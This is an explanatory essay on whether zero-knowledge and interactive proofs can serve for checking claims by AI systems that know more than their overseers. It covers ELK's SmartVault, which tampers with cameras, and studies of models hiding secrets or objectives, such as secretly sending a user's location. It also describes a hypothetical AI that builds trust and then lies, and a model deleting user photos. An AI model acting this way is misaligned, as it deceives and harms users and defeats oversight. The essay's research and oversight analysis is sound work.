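# Zero-knowledge proofs as a model for checking claims by AI systems that know more than their overseers

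## How a zero-knowledge proof works

Scalable oversight is the problem of checking an AI system's work when the checker could not have done that work, or lacks the resources to do it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert could check the answer by reading every page, but then the model would save no effort, and on harder tasks there may be no expert to ask. The overseer then has only the claim of a system that nobody yet has reason to trust, and cannot work out the answer alone.

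In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover who holds secret evidence convinces a weaker verifier that a statement is true without showing the evidence. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), along with the broader concept of an interactive proof, in which the two parties exchange messages and the verifier makes random choices. AI researchers have noticed the resemblance to overseeing an AI system that knows more than its overseer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) casts an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier, and describes the result as close to what safe training calls for. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day use neural networks for both roles, with a trusted verifier of limited power questioning stronger provers that it has no grounds to trust. Whether the resemblance holds up depends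 on parts of the protocol that summaries tend to skip.

### What both sides agree on beforehand

The prover makes a claim, and the verifier, the weaker party, checks it. The verifier follows a fixed procedure that must be efficient, which here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A brute-force search might need $2^n$ steps.

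A witness $w$ for a claim $x$ is a piece of data that makes $x$ easy to check. Kolli and Anand (2026) illustrate this with factoring in *Verification in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Goldwasser. The prover claims that a certain number is the product of two large primes. The verifier may be unable to find the primes, but once the prover sends them, the verifier can check the claim by multiplying them and quickly testing that both are prime.

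The two sides also have to agree on what counts as evidence. The relation, written $R(x, w)$, is the rule for which witnesses support which claims, and $R(x, w) = 1$ means that $w$ supports $x$. The verification predicate is the efficient procedure, known to both sides, that decides whether the relation holds. In the factoring case, the relation is "$w$ is a pair of primes whose product is $x$", and the predicate is the multiplication plus the two primality tests. The rule and the procedure are so similar in mathematics that textbooks seldom separate them. But people may agree on what would make a claim true and still have no procedure for telling whether a given piece of data meets that standard.

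A problem is in the class NP if there is an efficiently checkable relation $R$ such that a statement $x$ is true exactly when some $w$, of length at most polynomial in the length of $x$, gives $R(x, w) = 1$. The definition doesn't limit how hard $w$ is to find, so a prover with either far more computing power than the verifier or extra information about $x$ may be able to find a $w$ that the verifier can't.

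The obvious way to prove a statement in NP is to send the witness, but this reveals more than whether the statement is true. For example, a verifier checking whether a number has two prime factors also learns the factors. Goldwasser and her co-authors asked how much knowledge a proof must convey beyond the single bit "true", and they found cases where it must convey essentially none.

### The three guarantees

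A protocol counts as a zero-knowledge proof if it has three properties, each of them a statement about probability.

Completeness concerns true claims and honest parties. If $x$ is true and both sides follow the protocol, then

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x] = 1.$$

Some definitions allow a tiny chance of failure here, and little hangs on it.

Soundness concerns false claims. If $x$ is false, then for every prover $P^*$, whatever it does,

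$$\Pr[P^* \text{ gets } V \text{ to accept } x] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the designer can state in advance. "Every prover" includes ones that ignore the protocol and ones with unlimited computing power. (A protocol that is safe only against provers of limited power goes by the weaker name of argument.) As Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out, the verifier need not trust the machine it is talking to, or even know what it is. It has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. For anyone worried about a capable and possibly dishonest AI, this is the attractive part.

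The probability in the soundness condition is taken only over the verifier's coin tosses, so soundness bounds the chance of error separately for each false statement, including one that an adversary has picked. Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, notes from the same course, contrast this kind of guarantee with benchmark scores. A model that gets 90 per cent on a mathematics test is right on average over questions like those in the test, but its user still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer.

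Zero-knowledge concerns what the verifier gets out of a true claim. For every efficient verifier $V^*$, honest or not, there has to be an efficient program $S$, the simulator, which never talks to the prover and yet produces a fake record of the conversation that nobody can efficiently tell from a real one. Write $\text{view}(x)$ for everything $V^*$ sees in a real conversation about $x$, its own coin tosses included. Then for every true $x$ and every efficient test $D$,

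$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{view}(x)) = 1] - \Pr[D(S(x)) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(|x|),$$

where negl stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $x$ gets longer.

The 1985 paper explains the idea with a reporter and a police officer. If the reporter could generate at home the same conversations that a call to the officer would produce, with the same probabilities, the reporter would gain no knowledge by calling, however much the officer said. The paper likewise does not count a string of random bits as knowledge, since the recipient could have produced it by tossing coins.

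The first example Goldwasser and colleagues give also shows why the definition has to cover dishonest verifiers. A number $x$ is a quadratic residue modulo $m$ if some square leaves the same remainder as $x$ on division by $m$, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell without the factors of $m$. To check a prover's claim that $x$ is not a residue, the verifier picks random numbers $r$, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to send $r^2$ or $x r^2$, and asks the prover which it sent. If $x$ is a non-residue, then $r^2$ is a residue and $x r^2$ is not, so a powerful enough prover gets every answer right. If $x$ is a residue, the prover can't tell the two apart and has to guess at even odds. An honest verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, because it already knows how its own coins fell. A dishonest one can send numbers of its own choosing and get the prover to classify them,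 which it could not do alone. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a more elaborate protocol to prevent this.

Soundness and zero-knowledge are independent properties. Sending the prime factors is perfectly sound but hides nothing. If the prover stays silent and the verifier always accepts, the protocol is zero-knowledge but proves nothing. Zero-knowledge protects the prover and adds nothing to the verifier's confidence in the claim, so any assurance the overseer of an AI system might get from the scheme has to come from soundness.

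### Three colours and a locked box

The standard example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, presented in 1986 and published in full in 1991). A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. Finding a three-colouring of a large graph may be infeasible, but checking one takes a single comparison per edge. The statement $x$ is "this graph has a three-colouring", the witness is the colouring, and the predicate checks every edge.

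The protocol also needs a commitment, which works like a sealed box. It is hiding, meaning the verifier cannot tell what is inside until the prover opens it, and binding, meaning the prover cannot change the contents after sending it. Goldreich and his co-authors first describe the protocol with physical boxes, locks and keys, and then replace the boxes with encryption. To commit to a colour $c$, the prover picks a random string $r$ and sends $F = f(c, r)$, where $f$ is an encryption function known to both sides. To open the commitment, the prover sends $c$ and $r$, and the verifier recomputes $f(c, r)$ and checks that it equals $F$. Since each value of $F$ decrypts to only one colour, even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot open it as two different colours.

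One round then goes as follows.

1. The prover picks one of the six ways of renaming the three colours at random and recolours the whole graph accordingly. Red might become blue, green red, and blue green.
2. It commits to the new colour of every vertex, separately, and sends all the commitments.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random and names it.
4. The prover opens the commitments at the two ends of that edge and no others.
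5. The verifier rejects if an opening fails, if either value is not one of the three colours, or if the two colours are the same. Otherwise the parties start again with a new renaming and new commitments.

An honest prover passes every time, so the protocol is complete. For soundness, consider the smallest graph that cannot be three-coloured, which has four vertices and an edge between every pair, six edges in all. With only three colours, at least two vertices must share a colour, which makes the edge between them bad. A cheating prover does best with exactly one bad edge, and the verifier picks it with probability 1/6. Soundness also depends on the prover committing before the verifier names an edge, and on the commitments being binding. Otherwise the prover could always produce two different colours for the named edge.

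In general, a graph with $m$ edges and no three-colouring has at least one bad edge under any assignment of colours, so a cheat survives a round with probability at most $1 - 1/m$. This holds in every round, whatever the prover has learned from the earlier ones, because the verifier chooses afresh. After $k$ rounds the bound is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^k \le e^{-k/m}.$$

If the graph has 100 edges, a cheating prover escapes detection in one round with probability at most 0.99, and through 1,000 rounds with probability at most about 0.00004. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe $m^2$ rounds, which is 10,000 for this graph and brings the bound below $10^{-43}$.

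The number of rounds must grow with the number of edges in the graph. On a graph with a million edges, a prover with a single bad edge passes 1,000 rounds about 99.9 per cent of the time. How well random spot checks work depends on the fraction of possible checks that a false claim must fail. In three-colouring, a false claim is only guaranteed to fail one check in $m$, where $m$ is the number of edges.

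### Why the verifier could have written the transcript alone

In each round the verifier sees two different colours at the ends of one edge. Each of the six renamings turns the true colours of those two vertices into a different ordered pair: red and green, green and red, red and blue, and so on. The verifier therefore sees a random pair of different colours, which it could have produced without help.

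The prover renames the colours afresh each round to keep the verifier from learning the colouring. If the names stayed the same, the verifier could ask for one edge after another and record the answers until it had coloured the whole graph. The recorded names might differ from the prover's original ones, but a renamed colouring is still a valid witness.

This argument is only informal, because a dishonest verifier might choose its edge by staring at the commitments and looking for a pattern. The simulator deals with that case. It has no colouring. It does have the verifier's program, which it can run as often as it likes, and it works like this:

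1. Guess an edge at random, and give its two ends two different colours, also at random.
2. Fill the commitments for all the other vertices with junk, and hand the full set to the verifier's program.
3. If the program asks for the guessed edge, open its two ends and write the round into the record. If it asks for any other edge, throw the attempt away, set the program back to where it was, and go to step 1.

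The commitments hide the colours, so the verifier's program cannot tell junk from a real colouring and can avoid the guessed edge only by luck. Each guess succeeds with probability about $1/m$. For the graph with 100 edges and 1,000 rounds, the simulator needs about 100,000 attempts, which a computer can do quickly. The resulting record contains commitments to an illegal colouring, but nobody can see this without breaking the encryption. Anything the verifier could work out from a real conversation, it could also work out from this fake one, which it could have made by itself.

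The simulator knows no colouring, and it would run just as well on a graph that has none, yet its output looks like a successful proof. A cheating prover cannot do the same because the simulator can discard its wrong guesses about which edge will be picked, while a prover in a live conversation is caught at the first one. The verifier is convinced by having picked the edges personally, after the commitments arrived, so a recording of the exchange is no evidence to someone who was not there.

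The rounds go one at a time for the same reason. If the prover sent all 1,000 sets of commitments together, the simulator would have to guess 1,000 edges at once, with a one in $100^{1000}$ chance of getting them all right, and this way of showing that the protocol hides the colouring would no longer work. Goldreich and colleagues describe ways round this in which the verifier commits to all its questions before the prover sends anything, but these require further assumptions or give a weaker form of soundness.

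### From one puzzle to all of NP

The three-colouring protocol is important because it implies that, if one-way functions exist, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Before this result, all known zero-knowledge proofs were for problems from number theory.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. More exactly, an efficient program that receives $f(z)$ for a random $z$ has only a negligible chance of finding any input that $f$ maps to the same value. Cryptographers have many candidates and rely on them daily, but nobody has proved that a one-way function exists, so the theorem has to assume it. The only cryptographic tool the three-colouring protocol needs is a commitment scheme, and later researchers showed how to build one from any one-way function.

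Extending the proof from three-colouring to every other problem in NP relies on the fact that three-colouring is NP-complete. This means that any problem in NP has an efficient translation, called a reduction, that turns each statement $x$ into a graph $G_x$ that has a three-colouring exactly when $x$ is true. The reduction first breaks the computation of the verification predicate into small logical steps, so that "there is a $w$ that makes the predicate output 1" becomes a long list of simple conditions on true-or-false variables. It then turns each variable and each condition into a small piece of graph. Three vertices that are all neighbours fix which colour stands for "true", which for "false" and which is spare. Each variable becomes a pair of neighbouring vertices, one for the variable and one for its negation. Both are also neighbours of the spare vertex, so one must take the "true"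 colour and the other the "false" colour. Each condition becomes a piece of graph that can be completed with the three colours only if the colours of its variables satisfy the condition.

To prove $x$, the prover runs the three-colouring protocol on $G_x$, which both parties compute for themselves. Completeness and soundness carry over because $G_x$ is three-colourable exactly when $x$ is true.

The prover holds a witness for $x$ but needs a colouring of $G_x$. The textbook definition of NP-completeness does not guarantee an efficient way to convert the first into the second, but the standard reductions provide one, as Goldreich and colleagues note. An honest prover who already has the witness therefore needs no unusual computing power. The verifier knows $x$ as well as $G_x$, and might in principle use the extra information to learn something the proof should hide. Goldreich and colleagues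 rule this out by using a reduction that can also be reversed efficiently, so an efficient verifier could recover from the graph anything that $x$ contains.

The theorem applies widely. Gozon and Tian give the example of a sealed-bid auction. The auctioneer can decrypt the bids, and "this bidder submitted the highest of these encrypted bids" is a statement in NP, with the decrypted bids as the witness. So the auctioneer can prove to everyone who won without disclosing any of the bids.

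Goldreich and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof consisting of a single message exists only for problems that the verifier could have solved efficiently by itself using coin tosses. This limit on single-message proofs no longer holds if both sides receive a random string in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs that never accept a false statement are also possible only for those easy problems. For harder problems, a zero-knowledge proof must have some chance of accepting a false statement, though that chance can be very small.

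The theorem assumes that somebody has already written down a relation and an efficient predicate for it. The zero-knowledge protocol then follows mechanically, but in oversight the relation and predicate are often missing. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) works through a case in which an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The AI is the prover, the employer is the verifier, the conclusion is the statement, and the employee's medical records are the witness. But checking the conclusion against the records means asking a physician, and nobody can break a physician's judgement down into logical steps and turn it into a graph. Chiesa and colleagues prove that there is no general zero-knowledge method for checks that consult such an outside source.

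Completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists, but as Gozon and Tian observe, this leaves open how to train a model to be one. The table below pairs the parts of the protocol with what would have to play the same roles in AI oversight.

| Part of the protocol | In three-colouring | Supposed counterpart in oversight | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Party with the colouring | AI system, or the company that runs it | Yes |
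| Verifier | Efficient program with its own coins | Overseer, or a program acting for the overseer | Yes for a program; in doubt for a person, who follows no fixed procedure |
| Statement | "This graph has a three-colouring" | "This answer is true", "this advice is good" | In doubt: many such claims have no exact form |
| Witness | The colouring | Whatever the AI knows that supports its claim | In doubt: it may not exist as a checkable piece of data |
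| Relation and verification predicate | Different colours at the ends of every edge | Test of whether the evidence supports the claim | In doubt wherever the test needs human judgement or an experiment |
| Commitment | Sealed colours | Evidence that the AI fixes before it hears the questions | Yes, if the evidence is digital data |
| Completeness | Anyone with a colouring can pass | An honest AI with a true claim can pass | In doubt: training may not produce such a prover |
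| Soundness | No prover passes on an uncolourable graph, except with small probability | No AI gets a false claim past the overseer | Yes for the formal relation; in doubt for the claim people care about |
| Zero-knowledge | Verifier could have written the transcript alone | Confidential data stay hidden from the overseer | Yes for ordinary computations; in doubt when the check consults an outside source |

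## What the AI knows and whether it amounts to a witness

An AI system may know more than its overseer because it holds a piece of data that would settle the question, such as the factors of a number. It may also have more computing power, have seen things the overseer hasn't, or be better at forecasting and giving advice. It may even have information about its own aims and internal states that nobody outside can observe directly. A checkable piece of data is a witness, but it's much less clear that the other advantages come with one.

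### Data that anyone could check

An AI that has found the prime factors of a large number holds a witness, so the zero-knowledge theorem for NP applies directly. The theorem also covers formal proofs and some properties of software. However, soundness guarantees only that the claim is true, and therefore that a witness exists, not that the prover has it.

For some claims this makes an ordinary proof useless. If we keep only the remainders after division by 23, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat. So "13 is a power of 2" is true in this arithmetic, and anyone who knows the rule knows it without proof. The exponent is 7, which one can find here by counting along the list. For suitable numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to find the exponent, and people use such exponents as secret keys. Someone who logs in with such a key has to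 show that they have the exponent, since everybody already knows that one exists.

A proof of knowledge is a protocol that shows this. Suppose a prover $P^*$, honest or not, convinces the verifier of $x$ with probability $p$. The protocol is a proof of knowledge for the relation $R$, with knowledge error $\kappa$, if there is a single program, the knowledge extractor, that works against every prover with $p > \kappa$. It has to output some $w$ with $R(x, w) = 1$, in an expected number of steps of at most

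$$\frac{\text{poly}(|x|)}{p - \kappa}.$$

Like the simulator, the extractor can rewind $P^*$ to an earlier state and rerun it. The error $\kappa$ accounts for provers that convince the verifier by luck.

Claus Schnorr's protocol for secret exponents shows how an extractor does this. Let $x = 13$ be public and $w = 7$ be the prover's secret, with all powers taken modulo 23.

1. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $t = 2^r$. If $r = 3$, then $t = 8$.
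2. The verifier sends back a random number $c$ between 0 and 10, say 4.
3. The prover sends $s = r + cw$, reduced modulo 11 because the powers repeat after eleven steps. Here $3 + 28 = 31$, which reduces to 9.
4. The verifier accepts if $2^s = t \cdot x^c$. In this case both sides equal 6.

After the prover answers once, the extractor rewinds it to just after it sent $t$ and asks again with a different number, say 9. The prover still has $r = 3$, so its new answer is $3 + 63 = 66$, which is 0 modulo 11. Subtracting the second answer from the first removes $r$ and leaves $9 = (4 - 9)w$ modulo 11, whose only solution is $w = 7$. So if a prover can answer two different questions about the same $t$, the exponent can be computed from its answers. A prover that can answer only one of the eleven possible questions passes with probability 1/11, which is the knowledge error in this toy case and is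 negligible with realistic numbers.

An ordinary verifier can't use this trick, because it gets only one answer for each $t$ and can't rewind the prover. The three-colouring protocol has a similar extractor, which repeatedly rewinds the prover to the point just after it sent its commitments and asks for a different edge each time. If the prover can open every edge correctly, the extractor learns the whole colouring.

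In the technical sense used here, a prover knows $w$ if an efficient program with access to the prover can compute $w$. The prover needn't believe anything about $w$, or be able or willing to report it. A phone that stores a scrambled password next to the key for unscrambling it knows the password, even if no button on the phone will display it. An AI system that correctly asserts that a number has two prime factors may not know the factors. Every prover knows the factors of 15, because the program can find them without the prover's help.

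The extractor's success also depends on $R$, because it succeeds when it outputs a $w$ that passes the test. Without a test, "the AI knows this" has no cryptographic meaning. The same difficulty arises with an AI's knowledge of its own states, since even if we can easily write a program that outputs something, it is hard to say whether the output is right.

### Computing power with no certificate

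Two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the vertices turns one into the other, and that renaming is a short witness that they are. An AI that claims two graphs are *not* isomorphic is claiming that no renaming works, and two graphs with 20 vertices have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible renamings between them. Good software does far better than trying them all, but nobody has found a method that is provably efficient on every pair, or a short certificate that exists for every non-isomorphic pair. A powerful prover may therefore be certain that two graphs are not isomorphic but have no short proof to send.

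An interactive protocol gets round this. Gozon and Tian describe it for graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its vertices at random, and sends the shuffled graph $H$.
2. The prover names the graph that $H$ came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a new coin and a new shuffle.

Suppose $G_0$ is four vertices in a row and $G_1$ is one vertex joined to three others. The prover can tell which graph was shuffled, because one vertex in $G_1$ has three edges, no vertex in $G_0$ does, and shuffling doesn't change that. (The verifier could have noticed this alone, but on large graphs it may take a stronger prover.) If the two graphs are isomorphic, a random shuffle of $G_0$ has the same distribution as a random shuffle of $G_1$. $H$ then carries no information about the coin, so even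 a prover with unlimited computing power guesses right only half the time. It passes all $k$ rounds with probability $1/2^k$, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

Three-colouring takes about 1,400 rounds to give the same assurance on a graph with 100 edges. Each round of the non-isomorphism protocol has a one-in-two chance of catching a cheating prover, however large the graphs are.

Here the prover shows an ability to tell shuffled copies of the two graphs apart, which nobody could do if the claim were false. As in the protocol for quadratic non-residues, an honest verifier learns nothing more, but a dishonest one could send a third graph of its own and find out whether it is isomorphic to $G_0$. Gozon and Tian prevent this with a proof of knowledge in which the roles are reversed. Before the prover answers, the verifier proves in zero knowledge that it knows a shuffle that turns one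 of the two graphs into $H$, the graph it sent.

An AI doesn't always need a witness to prove a claim. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes exponentially long. But the general construction turns the claim into statements about polynomials, and Gozon and Tian doubt that a model trained on ordinary language would produce proofs in that form.

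The graph protocol works because the verifier can make up questions whose answers it already knows and which a prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Similarly, a wine expert could convince a sceptic that two wines differ by identifying which wine is in each glass that the sceptic has poured in secret. This requires a way of generating disguised test cases, which most claims that an overseer cares about don't provide. It's hard to see, for example, what the test cases would be for "this merger will harm consumers".

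### Things the overseer hasn't seen

An AI that runs a chemical plant may read thousands of sensors that no human looks at. If it claims that the pressure in a tank stayed below the limit all night, the supporting data exist and are easy to check, with one comparison per reading. The AI could give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a list of numbers all below the limit, but anyone could make up such a list without reading the sensors.

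Gozon and Tian give the example of someone who proves in zero-knowledge that their DNA differs from DNA found at a crime scene, without disclosing their own sequence. The proof compares two strings of letters, and Gozon and Tian note that some physical process has to produce those strings from blood samples. A guilty suspect who submits another person's sequence will therefore still have a valid proof.

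The usual repair is a digital signature. The laboratory or the sensor holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short string $\sigma$ from the data $d$. Anyone with the matching public key can check $\sigma$, and without the secret key it's infeasible to produce a valid signature on different data. The relation then becomes

$$R\big((pk, C), (d, \sigma)\big) = 1 \iff \text{Verify}(pk, d, \sigma) = 1 \text{ and } C(d) = 1,$$

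where $pk$ is the public key and $C$ is the condition that the data should meet. This relation is efficiently checkable, so it has a zero-knowledge proof. The AI can show that readings signed by the plant's own sensors meet the safety limit while keeping the readings confidential.

The AI can still satisfy this relation with misleading data. If the sensors signed 500 batches of readings and 499 were over the limit, the AI can use the one that wasn't. To prevent this, whoever writes the relation has to specify the tank, the date and the complete set of readings, and has to make sure the device signs that information too. These problems are solvable, but the cryptography doesn't detect them.

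A more serious problem is that a signature protects data only after the sensor has recorded them, so a camera with a false picture in front of its lens will still sign that picture correctly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI called SmartVault that guards a diamond in a building full of cameras and machinery. SmartVault might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with a camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

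Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, are worth having, but they don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might defeat any given arrangement, and they consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. The signed relation seems good enough for ordinary measurements made by instruments the AI doesn't control. But if the AI can act on the instrument or the thing being measured, the overseer has to trust the physical set-up, and no proof about the data reduces the need for that trust.

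### Forecasts and advice

Suppose an AI says there is a 90 per cent chance that a bridge will last another ten years. The obvious evidence is what happens to the bridge. Forecasters do get marked this way, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

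$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting $p = q$. An AI that wants a good score therefore has a reason to give its honest estimate. It can also send the forecast as a commitment and open it after the event, so that the forecast doesn't influence what happens.

Scoring forecasts requires many outcomes, because a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 90 per cent. Out of 100 independent events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 90 per cent, about 90 should happen, give or take three. If the true rate is 80 per cent, about 80 will happen, give or take four. A hundred outcomes are usually enough to tell these rates apart, but ten are not. Like a benchmark score, the resulting track record describes average performance and not the case at hand. An AI with a hidden purpose could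 also build up an excellent score by forecasting honestly on a thousand small matters, then lie on the large one.

In the protocol's terms, the outcome corresponds to the witness, and it doesn't exist yet when the AI makes the claim. This hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, because the overseer can wait, score the forecast and adjust. For the bridge, the score arrives ten years after the decision to keep it open. The score may arrive too late to use if the decision can't be undone, such as whether to release a system that may copy itself.

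Advice is harder to score than forecasting because people see only the result of the option they chose. If an AI recommends surgery and the patient recovers, nobody observes what would have happened without the operation. Randomised trials can settle this for a common treatment and a large group of patients, but not for one person's career or one country's treaty. People also often disagree about what a good result would be. Gozon and Tian use what a student should say to a professor as their example of a question too ambiguous to formalise. In practice, an overseer checks advice by asking someone with good judgement, and nobody can write that judgement down as a predicate.

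Parts of a forecast may still be provable. An AI can prove that a figure follows from a named climate model and a signed set of measurements, which rules out arithmetical errors and tampering with the inputs. The proof does not show whether the model describes the climate well, which was the overseer's original question.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The AI's remaining advantage is that it may have access to facts inside itself, including what it has worked out about the world and what it is trying to achieve. The problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), after the Alignment Research Center's report.

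SmartVault contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage humans would rate highly. Some of these actions may tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about it. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

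The natural way to train the reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, its attempts at tampering are obvious, and people can label every case with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's own variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, the direct translator looks for the position with the diamond in it and reports where that is.
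- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

People are always right on the easy cases, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and training favours neither. On a hard case with a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

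A reporter is meant to be something like a knowledge extractor, a procedure that computes what the AI knows from the AI itself. If two extractors return different factors for the same number, the verifier can multiply each pair to see which is right, but there is no such check when two reporters disagree about the diamond. ELK is hard because a relation for checking answers is missing exactly in the cases where people need the reporter. It would be just as hard if the AI were entirely cooperative and had merely learned the wrong way of answering.

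### Experiments with secrets the experimenters planted

Researchers can restore a relation by putting the knowledge into the model themselves. In the early experiments of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

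Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made the models more secretive. They trained one group to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, a second to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third to answer as though the user were of a particular sex while denying any knowledge of the user's sex. A smaller model, acting as auditor, was told what type of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the instruction. With techniques that got the secret-keeping model to continue a partly written text, where its training in secrecy had less effect, the auditor identified the instruction and the user's sex over 90 per cent of the time. The result for the user's sex is less impressive, since random guessing would be right half the time. The techniques were much less effective for the secret word.

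Methods that read the secret-keeper's internal activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. As a control, they took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. These gave the auditor almost no help, so the earlier help came from the planted knowledge and not from the auditor's guessing.

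In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train the reluctance away. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a false answer and then admits it when asked. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives. They then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task, the model was told to plan a day trip for the user while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address.

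Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and it made a false admission in at most 1 per cent of runs without one. Li and colleagues report that its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. The method still worked on three of the four tasks when the model had an innocent cover story ready. It didn't make the model any less likely to pursue the hidden objective.

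These are large effects from very little training data. But the hidden objective was text in the model's instructions, and the trained model reported what those instructions contained, whether or not it had succeeded in following them. An aim that a model picks up gradually in training may not exist as text anywhere, and the model may be unable to report it even if it is honest.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that their developers had trained to avoid certain subjects, which is a step closer to ordinary conditions. Asking such a model to judge whether its own answer was truthful worked well as a lie detector, and probes were an alternative that took less compute. Here too, the experimenters knew the facts the model was withholding.

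### Reports about internal states

An experimenter can go further with internal states and set them directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models from Anthropic, where he works. He recorded a model's activations while it read text about some concept, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activations during a later conversation. In one example the concept was text in capital letters. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the best place and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the production models gave no false alarms in a hundred trials without an injection.

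This test closely resembles the graph non-isomorphism protocol. The tester secretly decides whether to inject a concept, so they already know the right answer when they check whether the model can tell. A model with no access to its own state should answer "yes" equally often whether or not a concept was injected. The graph protocol comes with a proof that the prover can do better than chance only if the graphs are non-isomorphic. There is no similar proof that a model needs access to its own state to pass the injection test, and there may be other ways to pass.

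In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined whether Lindsey's test shows that models can introspect. Only Anthropic can alter the internals of the Claude models, so they used open ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which they left the activations alone and inserted an odd passage into the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often labelled this as an injected thought. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. So the models may have been detecting that something was unusual, without any specific access to their own activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original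 test doesn't show that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports a similar reading, since models detect an injection more readily than they identify what was injected.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model that knows something in the cryptographic sense without reporting it. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Whether anything in the model resembles pain is a separate question. Ferrara added this direction to a model's activations while it did a neutral task, then asked it what had changed, offering five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing. The direction also alters what the model writes, so Ferrara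 compared each report with one from a run in which the model saw only its own altered text.

Across 52,920 reports from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the internal state added almost nothing to accuracy. In 106 of the 108 combinations of model, wording, strength and emotion, no trial had a correct report with the state present and an incorrect one without it. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. When given the choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction injected and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction.

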